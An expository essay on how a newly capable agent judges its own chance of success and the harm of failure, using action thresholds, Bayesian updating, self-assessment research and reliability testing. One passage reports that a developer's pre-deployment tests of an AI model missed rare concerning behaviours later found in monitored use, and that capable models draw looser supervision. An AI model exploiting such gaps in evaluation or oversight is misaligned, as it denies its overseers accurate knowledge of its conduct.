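# How a newly capable agent can judge its own competence, and what errors in that judgment do to decisions about risky action

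## The decision and the quantities it depends on

Self-assessment of competence is an agent's judgment of how likely it is to succeed at a task. People make this judgment when they decide whether to drive in snow or accept a job, institutions when they decide whether to open a new line of work, and AI systems when they decide whether to carry out a step or hand it to someone else. Its accuracy matters most when a failed attempt does harm, because an agent that misjudges its chances can take risks it should have avoided or pass up actions it should have taken.

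A newly capable agent is a person, organisation or AI system that has recently gained an ability and has little or no record of using it where failure matters. To decide whether to use the ability, the agent needs to estimate its chance of success and the harm it will do if it fails. An experienced agent needs both estimates too, but it can check its estimate of success against its past results.

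### Why a new ability is a special case

A pilot who passed the licensing test last week has already logged dozens of hours, but under an instructor's supervision. *Risk Management For New Pilots* (2002), an article from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), puts student pilots' safety on a level with that of some pilots who have hundreds of hours. Once students leave supervision, the fatal accident rate nearly doubles. Their good record reflected the instructor's contribution as well as their own, and they now fly without the instructor.

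How long the danger lasts is harder to establish. The flight instructor Paul Craig proposed in 2001 that pilots run the greatest risk between about 50 and 350 flight hours, when they have mastered handling the aircraft but have met few emergencies. He relied on accident counts, and Knecht's *Predicting Accident Rates From General Aviation Pilot Total Flight Hours* (2015) showed that most of the pattern in such counts arises because fewer pilots have high hours. When Knecht divided by the number of pilots, accident rates still seemed to rise after certification, peak and then decline, and he found that the raised risk may last well beyond 2,000 hours. He calls these conclusions tentative because few pilots in his data had long experience. The absolute risk is small. AOPA counted 411 accidents from 2001 to 2010 among certificated pilots flying alone with 100 hours or less, while about 22,000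 people a year gained a certificate.

A laboratory with a new technique has a different problem. Suppose it has grown one line of cells for ten years with hardly a contaminated culture, and now begins to edit the cells' genes. Its record is good evidence that it can grow the cells, but little evidence that its edits will land in the right place in the genome. It may also fail to notice a misplaced edit, because the cells may still look healthy.

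How far success carries over between neighbouring tasks has to be measured, and some evidence from language models is discouraging. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examined models that estimate the probability of an outcome without training examples for the task. Performance varied widely even between tasks built on the same dataset, and success on quantities a user could check often did not carry over to a specific quantity the user could not check. The models' ratings of their own skill, based on a description of the task, were also a comparatively unreliable guide to performance.

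An AI system that is much more able than its predecessor combines these difficulties. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the developer's published account of the model's abilities and risks) describes such a case. The company kept the model out of agentic work in its internal tools for 24 hours while several teams tested it. They found no evidence of coherent harmful goals, and the company went ahead with internal use. The most concerning behaviour came to light only later, in monitored use. The tests had put too little pressure on the model in long working sessions, and many of the worst behaviours were so rare that finding them required a large number of transcripts. Comparing the model with its predecessor did not help either, because every version of Mythos Preview that the company had used looked less risky than the older Claude Opus 4.6 on tests that isolated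 a model's inclinations.

Records about other agents cannot remove a further problem with judging one's own competence, which is that a gap in an agent's knowledge can lower its chance of success without lowering its estimate of that chance. A pilot who does not know how ice builds up on a wing is more likely to crash in cloud, and for the same reason less likely to see any cause for worry before take-off. This may be part of why beginners often misjudge themselves. Anthropic, in its published guidance for the behaviour of its Claude models, gives a similar reason for caution about drastic action on the model's own initiative: a series of plausible-looking steps can lead Claude, as it can lead a person, to conclude that some unusual action is justified. Going over the same steps again may well produce the same conclusion.

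### Competence, self-estimates and how to compare them

Competence, written p, is the agent's true probability of success on a given kind of task under given conditions. One can think of p as the share of attempts that would succeed if the agent made very many without learning or tiring. Because p depends on the task and conditions, a pilot has no single p for flying, and has a lower p for landing in a strong crosswind than in still air.

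The self-estimate, written q, is the probability of success that the agent states before the attempt. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, point out that most research on language models' confidence measures it after the model has answered. When failure would have serious consequences, that is too late to help the agent decide whether to begin.

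Good self-estimates have two properties, calibration and discrimination, and an agent can have either without the other. Calibration means that the agent's stated probabilities match how often it succeeds, so it succeeds at about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% probability. Discrimination means that the agent gives higher probabilities to the tasks it will succeed at than to those it will fail.

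Suppose an agent attempts 100 repairs and succeeds at 90. If it put its chance of success at 0.90 before every repair, its calibration is perfect, but it has no discrimination, because its estimates didn't distinguish the ten failures from the successes. A second agent with the same record stated 0.70 before each success and 0.60 before each failure, which gives it perfect discrimination but poor calibration. The second agent is in some ways better placed to make decisions about risk. Once someone tells it that its repairs succeed when it states 0.70 and fail when it states 0.60, it can carry out the 90 that will work and decline the other ten, whereas the first agent can only accept or decline all 100.

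Barkan and colleagues measure discrimination by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This equals the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

An agent is overconfident if its self-estimates are on average above its true success rate, and underconfident if they are on average below it. In the example above, the agent that stated 0.70 and 0.60 had a mean estimate of 0.69 and a success rate of 0.90, so it was underconfident by 21 percentage points.

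Language models err in the other direction, toward overconfidence. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked several models to estimate, from the task description alone, their chance of completing command-line tasks. All were overconfident, by 13 points for GLM-5.2 up to 38 points for the small model Qwen3.5-9B. On harder tasks the models lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell, so these two gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

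Harm, L, is the loss that a failed action causes to the agent or others. G is the gain from success, in the same units. Both are uncertain, L usually more so, but for now we treat them as known. Abstaining means not taking the action, and has value 0 unless stated otherwise.

### The action threshold

An action that succeeds with probability p brings G with probability p and costs L with probability 1 − p. Its expected value is therefore

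pG − (1 − p)L.

Abstaining is worth 0, so the agent should be indifferent between the two when

pG − (1 − p)L = 0.

Multiplying out gives pG + pL = L, and hence

p = L / (G + L).

The action threshold is the probability of success above which acting has a higher expected value than abstaining. It depends only on the ratio of the harm from failure to the gain from success. If the two are equal, the threshold is 0.5. It rises to 0.8 when the harm is four times the gain, 0.9 at nine times, and 0.99 at 99 times.

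The same formula appears in medicine. Pauker and Kassirer compared the net benefit B of treating a patient who has a disease with the net harm H of treating one who does not, and concluded that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), which equals H/(B + H). Their later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added the option of running a diagnostic test before deciding, which produces two thresholds, one between withholding treatment and testing, and another between testing and treating without a test.

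The formula contains p, which the agent does not know. The agent can use its estimate q instead, and the quality of the decision then depends on how close q is to p. Barkan and colleagues observed this in an experiment with work contracts. A model could accept or decline each of a series of programming tasks, earning a dollar for each success and losing a dollar for each failure, so the threshold was 0.5. The researchers chose tasks that the model had an even chance of being able to solve, so accepting every task had an expected profit of zero, the same as declining every task. They found that the models' choices roughly maximised expected utility, given the probabilities the models stated. At least in that setting, the choices were poor because those probabilities were too high.

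The formula L/(G + L) holds exactly only when G and L already express how much the agent, or whoever it acts for, cares about each outcome. In the experiment, many of the larger models became much less willing to accept contracts after some experience of failure, although their stated chances of success fell only a little. The researchers interpreted this as risk aversion. If G and L are sums of money, a risk-averse agent will want a probability of success above L/(G + L).

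Giving abstention the value 0 is also an assumption. Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude should never regard an unhelpful response as automatically safe, because declining has direct and indirect downsides. If abstaining has some value A, the agent should act when pG − (1 − p)L exceeds A, and the threshold becomes (L + A)/(G + L). If abstaining does more harm than good, A is negative and the threshold falls.

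### A repair on a live system

The same numerical example applies throughout. An operator maintains the control system of an industrial plant. Until now, repairs had to wait for a planned shutdown, but the operator has just become able to make them while the plant is running. A successful live repair brings a gain of G = 1, while a failed one disturbs the process and does harm of L = 20. Abstaining, which means leaving the fault for the next shutdown, is worth 0.

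The action threshold is 20/21, or about 0.952. The operator should attempt the repair only if it would succeed more than about 19 times in 20.

Suppose that the operator believes the chance of success to be 0.98. The expected value of acting then appears to be

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = +0.58,

and the operator goes ahead. If the true probability is 0.90, the expected value is

0.90 × 1 − 0.10 × 20 = −1.10.

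Over a hundred such repairs the operator expects 98 successes and two failures, for a total of +58. The likely outcome is nearer to 90 successes and ten failures, for a total of −110. The operator's arithmetic is correct, but a 90% success rate is too low to justify acting when the harm is twenty times the gain, even though someone who succeeds nine times in ten would ordinarily be called good at the job. Even if leaving the fault alone caused a loss as large as the gain from a successful repair, so that A = −1, the threshold would fall only to 19/21, about 0.905, which is still just above the operator's true competence.

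### Control and power

A new ability can change both p and L, so it helps to name the two effects separately. Control is the degree to which an agent does what it intends. Shepherd (2013), in *The contours of control*, treats it as something an agent possesses or exercises to a greater or lesser degree in a given circumstance. Competence, as defined above, is one way to measure it. Power is how much change the agent's actions cause, intended or not. The operator gained power on the day live repairs became possible. Control over those repairs comes with practice, and probably more slowly.

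Anthropic regarded Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to date and also as probably its greatest alignment-related risk, and explained why by comparing it to a mountaineering guide. A seasoned guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice does, because clients hire seasoned guides for harder climbs in more remote places. Anthropic added that people have an incentive to supervise a more capable model less closely. Greater skill thus leads to larger stakes and fewer checks, which together can outweigh the gain in care.

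Suppose a second operator has a true competence of 0.96 and faces the same stakes as before. Acting is worth 0.96 − 0.80 = +0.16, so this operator is right to make repairs. A new tool then raises its competence to 0.98, but the tool works on several linked systems at once and raises the harm of a failure from 20 to 100. The threshold rises to 100/101, about 0.990, and the value of acting drops to 0.98 − 2.00 = −1.02. The operator should now abstain, even though it fails half as often as before. If the gain had also grown fivefold, the threshold would have stayed at 0.952 and the tool would have been well worth using. More power therefore favors abstaining only when harm grows faster than gain and competence does not rise enough to compensate.

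Self-knowledge may also lag behind capability. Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which tasks they could do, although the Claude models showed a trend of improvement. They tested models from 2025 and earlier. Later results in *Blind Spots* give some support to the more hopeful view that self-knowledge improves with capability, since the smaller models in that paper were worse calibrated.

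In his essay *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that people have a duty to seek knowledge adequate to the causal power of their actions. He doubted that they could ever fully meet this duty, because their ability to predict consequences lags behind the technical knowledge that lets them act. For a newly capable agent, the duty is heaviest at the start, when it already has the power to act but has no track record.

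The following steps are in the order a newly capable agent would take them. The agent makes a first estimate of its chance of success, tests the ability, checks its predictions against the results and corrects them, and estimates the harm a failure would cause. It can then work out how errors in those estimates affect the expected value of acting, and judge how far to trust its own corrections. Finally, it chooses whether to act, test further, ask someone else or abstain.

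## Forming a first estimate without a track record

The operator who put the chance of a successful live repair at 0.98 had never made one. An agent in this position can base its first estimate on the success rate of others who were new to the same ability, its own record at the most similar task it already performs, or a breakdown of the new task into steps. These methods often give results that differ by several percentage points, which can decide whether the agent acts when the action threshold is 0.952.

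### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the group of past cases whose success rate an agent takes as its estimate. Suppose operators at other plants succeeded in 45 of their first 50 live repairs, and this operator succeeded in 98 of its last 100 repairs during shutdowns. The first class gives an estimate of 0.90 and the second gives 0.98, on opposite sides of the threshold.

The newcomers' record is useful mainly because it includes failures that no newcomer foresaw, which a self-estimate leaves out. But it may be too short to support a firm conclusion. If newcomers' true success rate were exactly at the threshold, they would still fail five or more times in 50 about 9% of the time. Plants may also not report failures, or may have supervised their newcomers, as flying schools do with student pilots. And the plants that tried live repairs first may have had the best staff.

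People seem to forget about this kind of selection when they compare themselves with others. Collins's *Overconfidence*, a chapter on behavioural economics, discusses an experiment by Camerer and Lovallo on market entry. The participants had chosen to take part because they thought they were skilled, and they seemed to overlook that their competitors had done the same. An operator who adjusts the 0.90 upward because it is more careful than most may be making this mistake, since careful operators may be the only ones who attempted live repairs.

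The agent's record on an older task has the advantage of reflecting its own habits and equipment. But as with the laboratory's cell cultures, success at the old task may be little evidence about the new one. The operator's 98 successes, for example, all came while the process stood still. Even when the task hasn't changed, the agent has to decide how much of its record to count. Goodie and Young (2007), in *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty*, give the example of the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal. By the end of the 2006–07 season, he had made 52.5% of his free throws over his career but only 42.2% that season, and either number could serve as the estimate for his next throw.

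Breaking a task into steps works even when nobody has done the task before, and it shows which step most needs attention. Suppose a live repair has five steps, and the operator gives each a 0.99 chance of going right once the steps before it have gone right. The chance that all five succeed is 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, just under the threshold. Small errors add up quickly. If the true figure for each step is 0.98, the product falls to 0.904. It falls about as far if the five estimates are correct but the operator has left out a sixth step with a 0.95 chance of success. An agent can also underestimate its chance of success by multiplying the steps' overall success rates when failures tend to occur together. If all five steps fail on the same bad days and otherwise succeed, the repair works 99% of the time.

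When failure would be serious, the newcomers' rate is usually the safest starting estimate, because the other two methods depend more on the agent's own idea of what could go wrong. The agent may then have reason to adjust that estimate, and the size of the adjustment should depend on how reliable its information about itself is.

### Why estimates lean toward expectations

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, modelled this kind of adjustment for a person who has just taken a quiz and does not yet know the score. The true score X is the sum of S, the average score on the quiz, and D, the person's own difference from the average. Before the quiz the person expects a score of m. Taking the quiz gives the person an impression, Y = X + E, which is right on average but contains a random error E. If all these quantities follow normal distributions, Bayes's rule gives the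 best estimate after an impression y as

estimate = w·m + (1 − w)·y, with w = v_E / (v_S + v_D + v_E).

Each v is the variance of the quantity in its subscript, and w is the weight on the prior expectation. A vaguer impression has a larger v_E and leaves the estimate closer to m. (The published formula has v_D in the numerator as well. That can't be right, because it would keep some weight on the prior even when the impression contains no error, a case in which Moore and Healy themselves have the estimate equal the true score.)

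The same formula holds for some other distributions, so it can illustrate the operator's problem. Let the operator start from its shutdown record, m = 0.98, and then form an impression by studying the procedure for live repairs. Suppose this impression is right on average, so that it centres on the true value of 0.90, but its error variance is three times the variance of the prior. Then w = 3/4, and the average estimate is

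0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.96.

That is above the threshold, so the operator goes ahead with repairs that lose 1.10 each on average. A second agent faces the same stakes but expected a competence of only 0.94, when its true competence is 0.98. With the same weights, its average estimate is 0.95, just under the threshold, so it gives up repairs worth +0.58 each. Neither agent reasoned badly from its starting point, but the first overestimates itself because the task is harder than it expected, and the second underestimates itself because the task is easier.

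Psychologists call this pattern the hard–easy effect. To test their account of it, Moore and Healy gave 82 participants at Carnegie Mellon University 18 ten-question quizzes, split equally among easy, medium and hard. Participants stated a probability for every possible score, under a payment rule that rewarded honest answers. Before seeing a quiz, they expected an average score of 5.36, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen other participant. On hard quizzes, they scored an average of 0.71 but afterwards believed they had scored 1.50. On easy quizzes, they scored 8.86 and believed they had scored 8.64. On medium quizzes, their beliefs matched their scores almost exactly.

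These averages imply a weight on the prior of about 0.17 for hard quizzes and 0.06 for easy ones, so the prior has a modest effect on people who have just done the task. It should have a stronger effect on an agent that has only read about the task. Beliefs about other people lean further toward the prior, since people know less about others than about themselves. Participants therefore thought they had done worse than others on hard quizzes and better on easy ones, and they exaggerated both differences. An agent that believes it is worse than its peers may therefore still overestimate its chance of success.

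Participants were also too sure of their estimates. The ranges they gave about 90% probability contained the true score 73% of the time overall, and only 55% of the time for estimates made before they saw the quiz. The model doesn't explain this excess certainty. A newly capable agent therefore has reason to treat a first estimate of 0.98 as the middle of a wide range.

Because estimates are pulled toward expectations, an agent whose ability has just jumped will tend to underrate how much its actions can change if its expectations come from its earlier self. Its control over the new ability may well be worse than its control over the old one, and it will tend to overrate that control. Both errors make it more willing to take risky action. Suppose a failed repair during a shutdown does harm of 4, while a failed live repair does 20. With a weight of 3/4 on the old figure, the operator estimates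 the harm of a failed live repair at 8 and the threshold at 8/9 (0.889). It would then go ahead even if it knew that its competence was exactly 0.90. Moore and Healy did not test this inference from the model, and it fails when the agent has exaggerated hopes for its new ability.

### After the first few attempts

Complete beginners may judge themselves better than people who have begun to learn. In *Overconfidence among beginners*, Sanchez and Dunning (2018) report six studies, four of which taught participants to make judgments from several uncertain clues, such as diagnosing "zombie diseases" from physical symptoms. The diseases were fictitious, so nobody had experience with them, and participants learned after every case whether they had been right. Dunning describes this design in an article that Hot Air reposted as *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple* (2022).

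Participants were suitably cautious at first. After a few cases their confidence rose sharply and exceeded their accuracy, a pattern Sanchez and Dunning call a "beginner's bubble". They attributed the bubble to error-filled theories that participants had enthusiastically formed from very few cases. Participants refined these theories as later cases challenged them, and their confidence levelled off for a time. The remaining two studies found a similar pattern in financial literacy across the life course. Young adults' ratings of their own financial knowledge rose steeply, while their actual knowledge grew slowly and steadily throughout adulthood.

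The operator may therefore be in more danger after three successful live repairs than before the first, when it at least knows that it has no record. Three successes are weak evidence, since an operator with a true competence of 0.90 will get them 73% of the time, but they are enough for the operator to form a theory of why its repairs work. An agent risks forming its first estimate after a few lucky attempts and mistaking that estimate for experience.

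### Low skill and poor self-knowledge

The best-known finding about self-assessment is the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overestimate how well they do it. In 1999 Kruger and Dunning tested undergraduates on logical reasoning, grammar and humour and asked them to rate their own performance. On average, those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning proposed that these students misjudged themselves because the knowledge needed to answer well is also needed to recognise a good answer. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of doctors' self-assessment, cites several medical studies that found the same pattern and accepts this explanation for most domains.

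Critics reply that much of the pattern would appear even if skill had no connection with self-knowledge. In *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) fit the data almost perfectly without assuming a psychological cause, using a statistical model that accounts for the limits of the scale. Suppose, for example, that everyone misjudges their percentile by 20 points, half of them upward and half downward, but no one can answer below 0 or above 100. People at the 5th percentile then answer 25 or 0, an average of 12.5, and people at the 95th answer 75 or 100, an average of 87.5. The weakest appear overconfident and the strongest underconfident, though both groups judge themselves equally well. This effect may explain some of the overestimation on the hard quizzes in Moore and Healy's experiment, because a person who scored 0.71 has little room to guess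 too low.

However, random error can't account for all of Kruger and Dunning's figures. People who knew they had no information about their own rank would put themselves at the 50th percentile on average. The students put themselves at the 62nd, so they must also have had a general tendency to rate themselves highly. Comparing average self-ratings isn't enough to show whether low performers also have worse insight.

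Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, addressed it with two versions of a Bayesian model. In both, a person starts with a belief about their ability and updates it on how many problems they think they solved. If the chance of solving a problem is c, and the person misjudges whether an answer was right with probability ε, then, leaving guessing aside, the share of problems the person believes they solved is

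(1 − ε)c + ε(1 − c).

In the first version, ε is the same for everyone. With ε = 0.3, a person who solves 10% of the problems thinks they solved 34%, and a person who solves 90% thinks they solved 66%. In the second version, ε falls as skill rises. If ε is still 0.3 for the weaker person but 0.05 for the stronger, the weaker person still thinks they solved 34%, but the stronger thinks they solved 86%. Most of the error is now among the less skilled, as in the original finding. People who know that they judge their answers unreliably will also give those judgments less weight and stay closer to their earlier beliefs about their ability.

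An optimistic prior in the first version can produce a similar lopsided pattern, so telling the versions apart requires measuring precisely how self-estimates change with score. Jansen and colleagues therefore repeated two of Kruger and Dunning's studies, on grammar and logical reasoning, with about 4,000 participants each. The data favoured the second version. A forerunner, *Modeling the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, had found only weak support for a link between skill and insight in two earlier experiments, so the link may be too weak to detect without large samples.

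McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, took a different view after a preregistered study with pattern-completion puzzles. Poor performers' confidence judgments drew on less information about whether their answers were right, much as Jansen and colleagues found. But McIntosh and colleagues also measured how well people used the information they had, and this was unrelated to performance. They concluded that unskilled people do not have a separate defect in self-judgment. The two results are compatible if people who barely understand a problem have few clues to whether their answer is right. The effect may also depend on the domain, since *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* found no strong evidence of it in that area.

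The point on which these studies agree matters more to a newly capable agent than the one they dispute. When an agent's competence is low, its impression of its own performance contains less information, and so deserves less weight relative to the record of others. The agent doesn't know whether its competence is low, but it can ask whether it would recognise a failed attempt, and rely more on the record of others if it is unsure.

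### Developers with a new tool

Experienced people can misjudge how a new tool changes their abilities even when they judge the work itself quite well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. Sixteen software developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on projects where they had about five years' experience. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use the tools on that task.

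The developers expected AI tools to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed the tools had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the tools were available, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts did no better, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers had fair discrimination between long and short tasks. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 with the tools and 0.59 without. But they were badly wrong about the effect of the tools, and experience corrected that belief very little, perhaps because each developer did each task only once and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Their estimate moved from −24% to −20% when the truth was +19%. In Moore and Healy's formula, that corresponds to a weight of about 0.91 on the prior, so impressions of one's own speed seem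 to be a very weak signal.

The result may not apply to later tools. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they knew their large, mature projects unusually well. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. For the ten who had taken part before, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that gained most, and METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. A forecast of 24% may therefore have become more accurate simply because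 the tools improved, with no change in how well the developers judged them.

The follow-up also showed that it can be hard to decide what a new ability enables someone to do. Some developers told METR that they now attempted different kinds of work. In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) therefore asked how much more value they created with AI, because time saved on old tasks can give a different answer. The replies are still self-reports, which were very inaccurate in the first trial.

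### When apparent overconfidence is rational

The economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra argued in *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011) that a majority of people can rate themselves better than the median without making any mistake. Consider 100 new operators, of whom 50 succeed at 98% of live repairs and 50 at 80%. Each operator knows these figures but not which group they belong to. If each attempts one repair, about 49 of the better operators and 40 of the others succeed. Each of the 89 successful operators should estimate a 49/89, or 55%, chance of being in the better half. A survey would show 89% of operators rating themselves above the median, and all of them would be reasoning correctly. The 11 who failed should each estimate a 1/11 chance, which makes the average estimate across all 100 exactly 50%.

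The number of people who think they are above the median is therefore poor evidence of bias. The probabilities they state are more informative. If a share x of a group give themselves at least probability r of being in the top half, and they are calibrated, then at least x × r of the whole group must be in the top half, so x × r cannot exceed 0.5. In the example, 89 of the 100 operators each claim a probability of 0.55, and the product is 0.49. If they had each claimed 0.70, the product would have been 0.62, and at least some of them would have been overconfident.

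Another test compares average belief with average performance over a full range of tasks, because even a rational agent would look overconfident if tested only on hard ones. Moore and Healy's participants were fairly accurate by this test. Across all three levels of difficulty, they estimated after the quizzes that they had scored 5.36 on average, the same as they had expected beforehand, and they actually scored 5.16. Their overly narrow ranges are harder to explain as rational, since a rational person's 90% ranges should contain the truth about 90% of the time.

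The METR trial covered 246 tasks, but the developers' errors about the tools all depended on the same unknown, how much early-2025 AI would help in projects like theirs. Reasonable people can all be wrong about a single fact, so the trial is weaker evidence of irrationality than it looks. It does show that a first estimate can be far off even when informed outsiders agree with it.

An error that grows as people receive good feedback would be stronger evidence of bias. Rational learners who start out well calibrated should not, on average, become overconfident as they learn. Sanchez and Dunning's participants did become overconfident. This "beginner's bubble" is hard to explain as sound reasoning unless the participants began with badly mistaken ideas about how informative the symptoms were.

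### Betting on one's own skill

An agent can also take too much risk for its level of confidence, because people are more willing to gamble on their own skill than on chance. In the first experiment by Goodie and Young, 226 students compared the populations of American states or cities and stated their confidence in each answer. They could then accept or decline a bet that was fair if their confidence was accurate. For example, a student who was 75% sure might win 100 points or lose 300, which puts the action threshold at 0.75. Half of the students knew they were betting on their answers. The others saw what looked like a random draw with the same odds, though their earlier answers secretly decided the result. Students accepted 75.8% of the bets on their answers and 55.5% of the apparently random ones. They played only for points, so the gap might be smaller with real losses.

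Goodie and Young describe experiments by Heath and Tversky (1991) in which people chose between betting on their own answer and betting on a lottery whose chance of winning equalled their stated confidence. People were overconfident, so the lottery was the better bet, and their preference for their own answers cost them 15% of their expected earnings. Heath and Tversky thought that people prefer to bet on themselves only where they feel competent. Goodie and Young's results gave more support to the view that people do so wherever skill can affect the outcome, even if they don't yet have that skill. A newly capable agent with this tendency would favour bets on its new ability before it was good at using it.

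Goodie and Young point out that taking such a bet at a loss can be reasonable, because the attempt may build skill that makes later bets worth taking. For the operator, each live repair at a competence of 0.90 loses 1.10 on average, so the skill gained would have to be worth more than that. Rehearsing on equipment where failure does little harm might build the same skill with a smaller expected loss.

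## Testing the ability before relying on it

Before the first live repair, the operator can rehearse on a test rig, a copy of part of the plant. Mistakes on the rig do almost no harm, and the operator can use its successes and failures there to correct its first estimate. How many successes it needs depends on what it believed beforehand, how much protection against error it wants, and whether the rehearsals resemble real repairs.

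### Updating on successes and failures

A common method describes the agent's uncertainty about its competence p with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). The density of this distribution is proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1),

and its mean is a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) gives every value of p between 0 and 1 the same weight, so statisticians call it uniform. Raising a moves the belief toward success and raising b moves it toward failure. The larger their sum, the more evidence it takes to change the belief.

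If the agent's competence is p, a particular series of s successes and f failures has probability p^s × (1 − p)^f. Bayes's rule multiplies this by the density above, and the product has the same form, with a + s in place of a and b + f in place of b. The agent therefore only has to add its successes to a and its failures to b. Its new mean, the posterior mean, is

(a + s) / (a + b + s + f).

The expected value of a single repair, pG − (1 − p)L, rises in a straight line with p, so the agent can put the posterior mean in place of p. The mean exceeds the action threshold L/(G + L) exactly when

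(a + s) / (b + f) > L/G.

In the running example, L/G is 20. Starting from a uniform prior (the belief held before testing), 19 successes without a failure bring the left side to 20/1 and the mean to 20/21. The operator is then indifferent, and a twentieth success makes acting the better choice. After only ten straight successes, the mean is 11/12, or about 0.917, and the expected value of a live repair is 11/12 − 20/12 = −0.75.

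Other priors give very different answers. For each prior, the table shows how many clean trials bring the mean to 20/21 and how likely an operator with a true competence of 0.90 or 0.98 is to achieve them.

| Prior | Mean before testing | Clean trials needed | Chance of achieving them if p = 0.90 | Chance of achieving them if p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(9, 1) | 0.90 | 11 | 31% | 80% |
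| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 19 | 14% | 68% |
| Beta(45, 5) | 0.90 | 55 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 0.10 | 179 | almost 0 | 3% |

Beta(9, 1) and Beta(45, 5) have the same mean, but the first requires 11 trials and the second 55, because the second is a much firmer belief that the rate is near 0.90. An operator could get Beta(45, 5) by treating the newcomers' record of 45 successes in 50 live repairs as its own. That would be right only if all newcomers were equally competent. If they differ a lot, their record is weaker evidence about any one of them, and a weaker prior such as Beta(9, 1) is more reasonable.

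Each failure during testing must be offset by 20 further successes, so b′ failures require 20b′ successes. An operator with a competence of 0.90 averages nine successes per failure and falls further behind this requirement as testing continues, while one with a competence of 0.98 averages 49 and gets ahead. Enough trials will therefore distinguish the two, but in a short series luck may hide the difference.

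### Asking for a guarantee

An inspector who must approve the operator may not want to rely on anyone's prior. The inspector can instead ask which failure rates the results make implausible. If the true failure rate is u, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − u)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of u at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the bound is roughly

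u = 3/n.

This approximation is called the rule of three. After 30 clean trials, for example, the bound on the failure rate is about 10%.

Live repairs are worthwhile only if the operator's failure rate is below 1/21. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 63 trials without a failure. The exact number is 62, the smallest n for which (20/21)^n is at most 0.05. After 19 trials without a failure, a failure rate of 14.6% still can't be ruled out at the same confidence level, and at that rate each repair would lose 2.06 on average.

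The 95% means that an operator at or below the threshold would pass 62 trials without failure at most 5% of the time. The chance that an operator who passes is good enough need not be 95%, because it also depends on what share of operators were good enough to begin with.

The two criteria require different numbers of clean trials, 19 and 62, because they protect against different things. After 19 clean trials from a uniform prior, the operator has about a 62% chance of being above the threshold, and the possible gains if it is above just balance the possible losses if it is below. After 62 clean trials, the mean is 63/64 and a repair has an expected value of +0.67. An operator that trusts its prior loses by waiting that long if G and L cover everything at stake. A regulator who approves hundreds of operators by the same rule has more reason to insist on the guarantee. But requiring 62 clean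 trials also holds back good operators. One with a true competence of 0.98 has only a 29% chance of completing them without a failure.

### Failures too rare to find

Both criteria require more trials as the harm grows relative to the gain. Suppose the operator's true competence is 0.98, so that each repair is worth +0.58 counting only ordinary failures, and that some rare mistake would destroy the plant, with a harm of 1,000,000. The repairs are worth making only if the chance of that mistake is below about 1 in 1.7 million per repair. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about five million trials without the mistake.

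Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, made the same kind of calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common, so the same fleet would need two months without one to show that its injury rate is no higher.

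A record with no fatal accidents is also the most favourable case. If the cars do have fatal accidents but are really 20% safer than human drivers, they would need to drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing a statistically significant improvement, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. A larger fleet would finish sooner but would still have to drive the same total number of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test driving alone. They recommended adding methods such as simulation and pilot studies, but warned that some uncertainty would remain.

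The software-reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion earlier. For an observer who starts in ignorance, they showed that the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t + t₀).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is thus an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours. The observer can be 95% confident of no failure for only about the next 53 hours. Civil aircraft systems were required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This was reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. But testing couldn't show that a system met the requirement, because a billion hours is more than 100,000 years.

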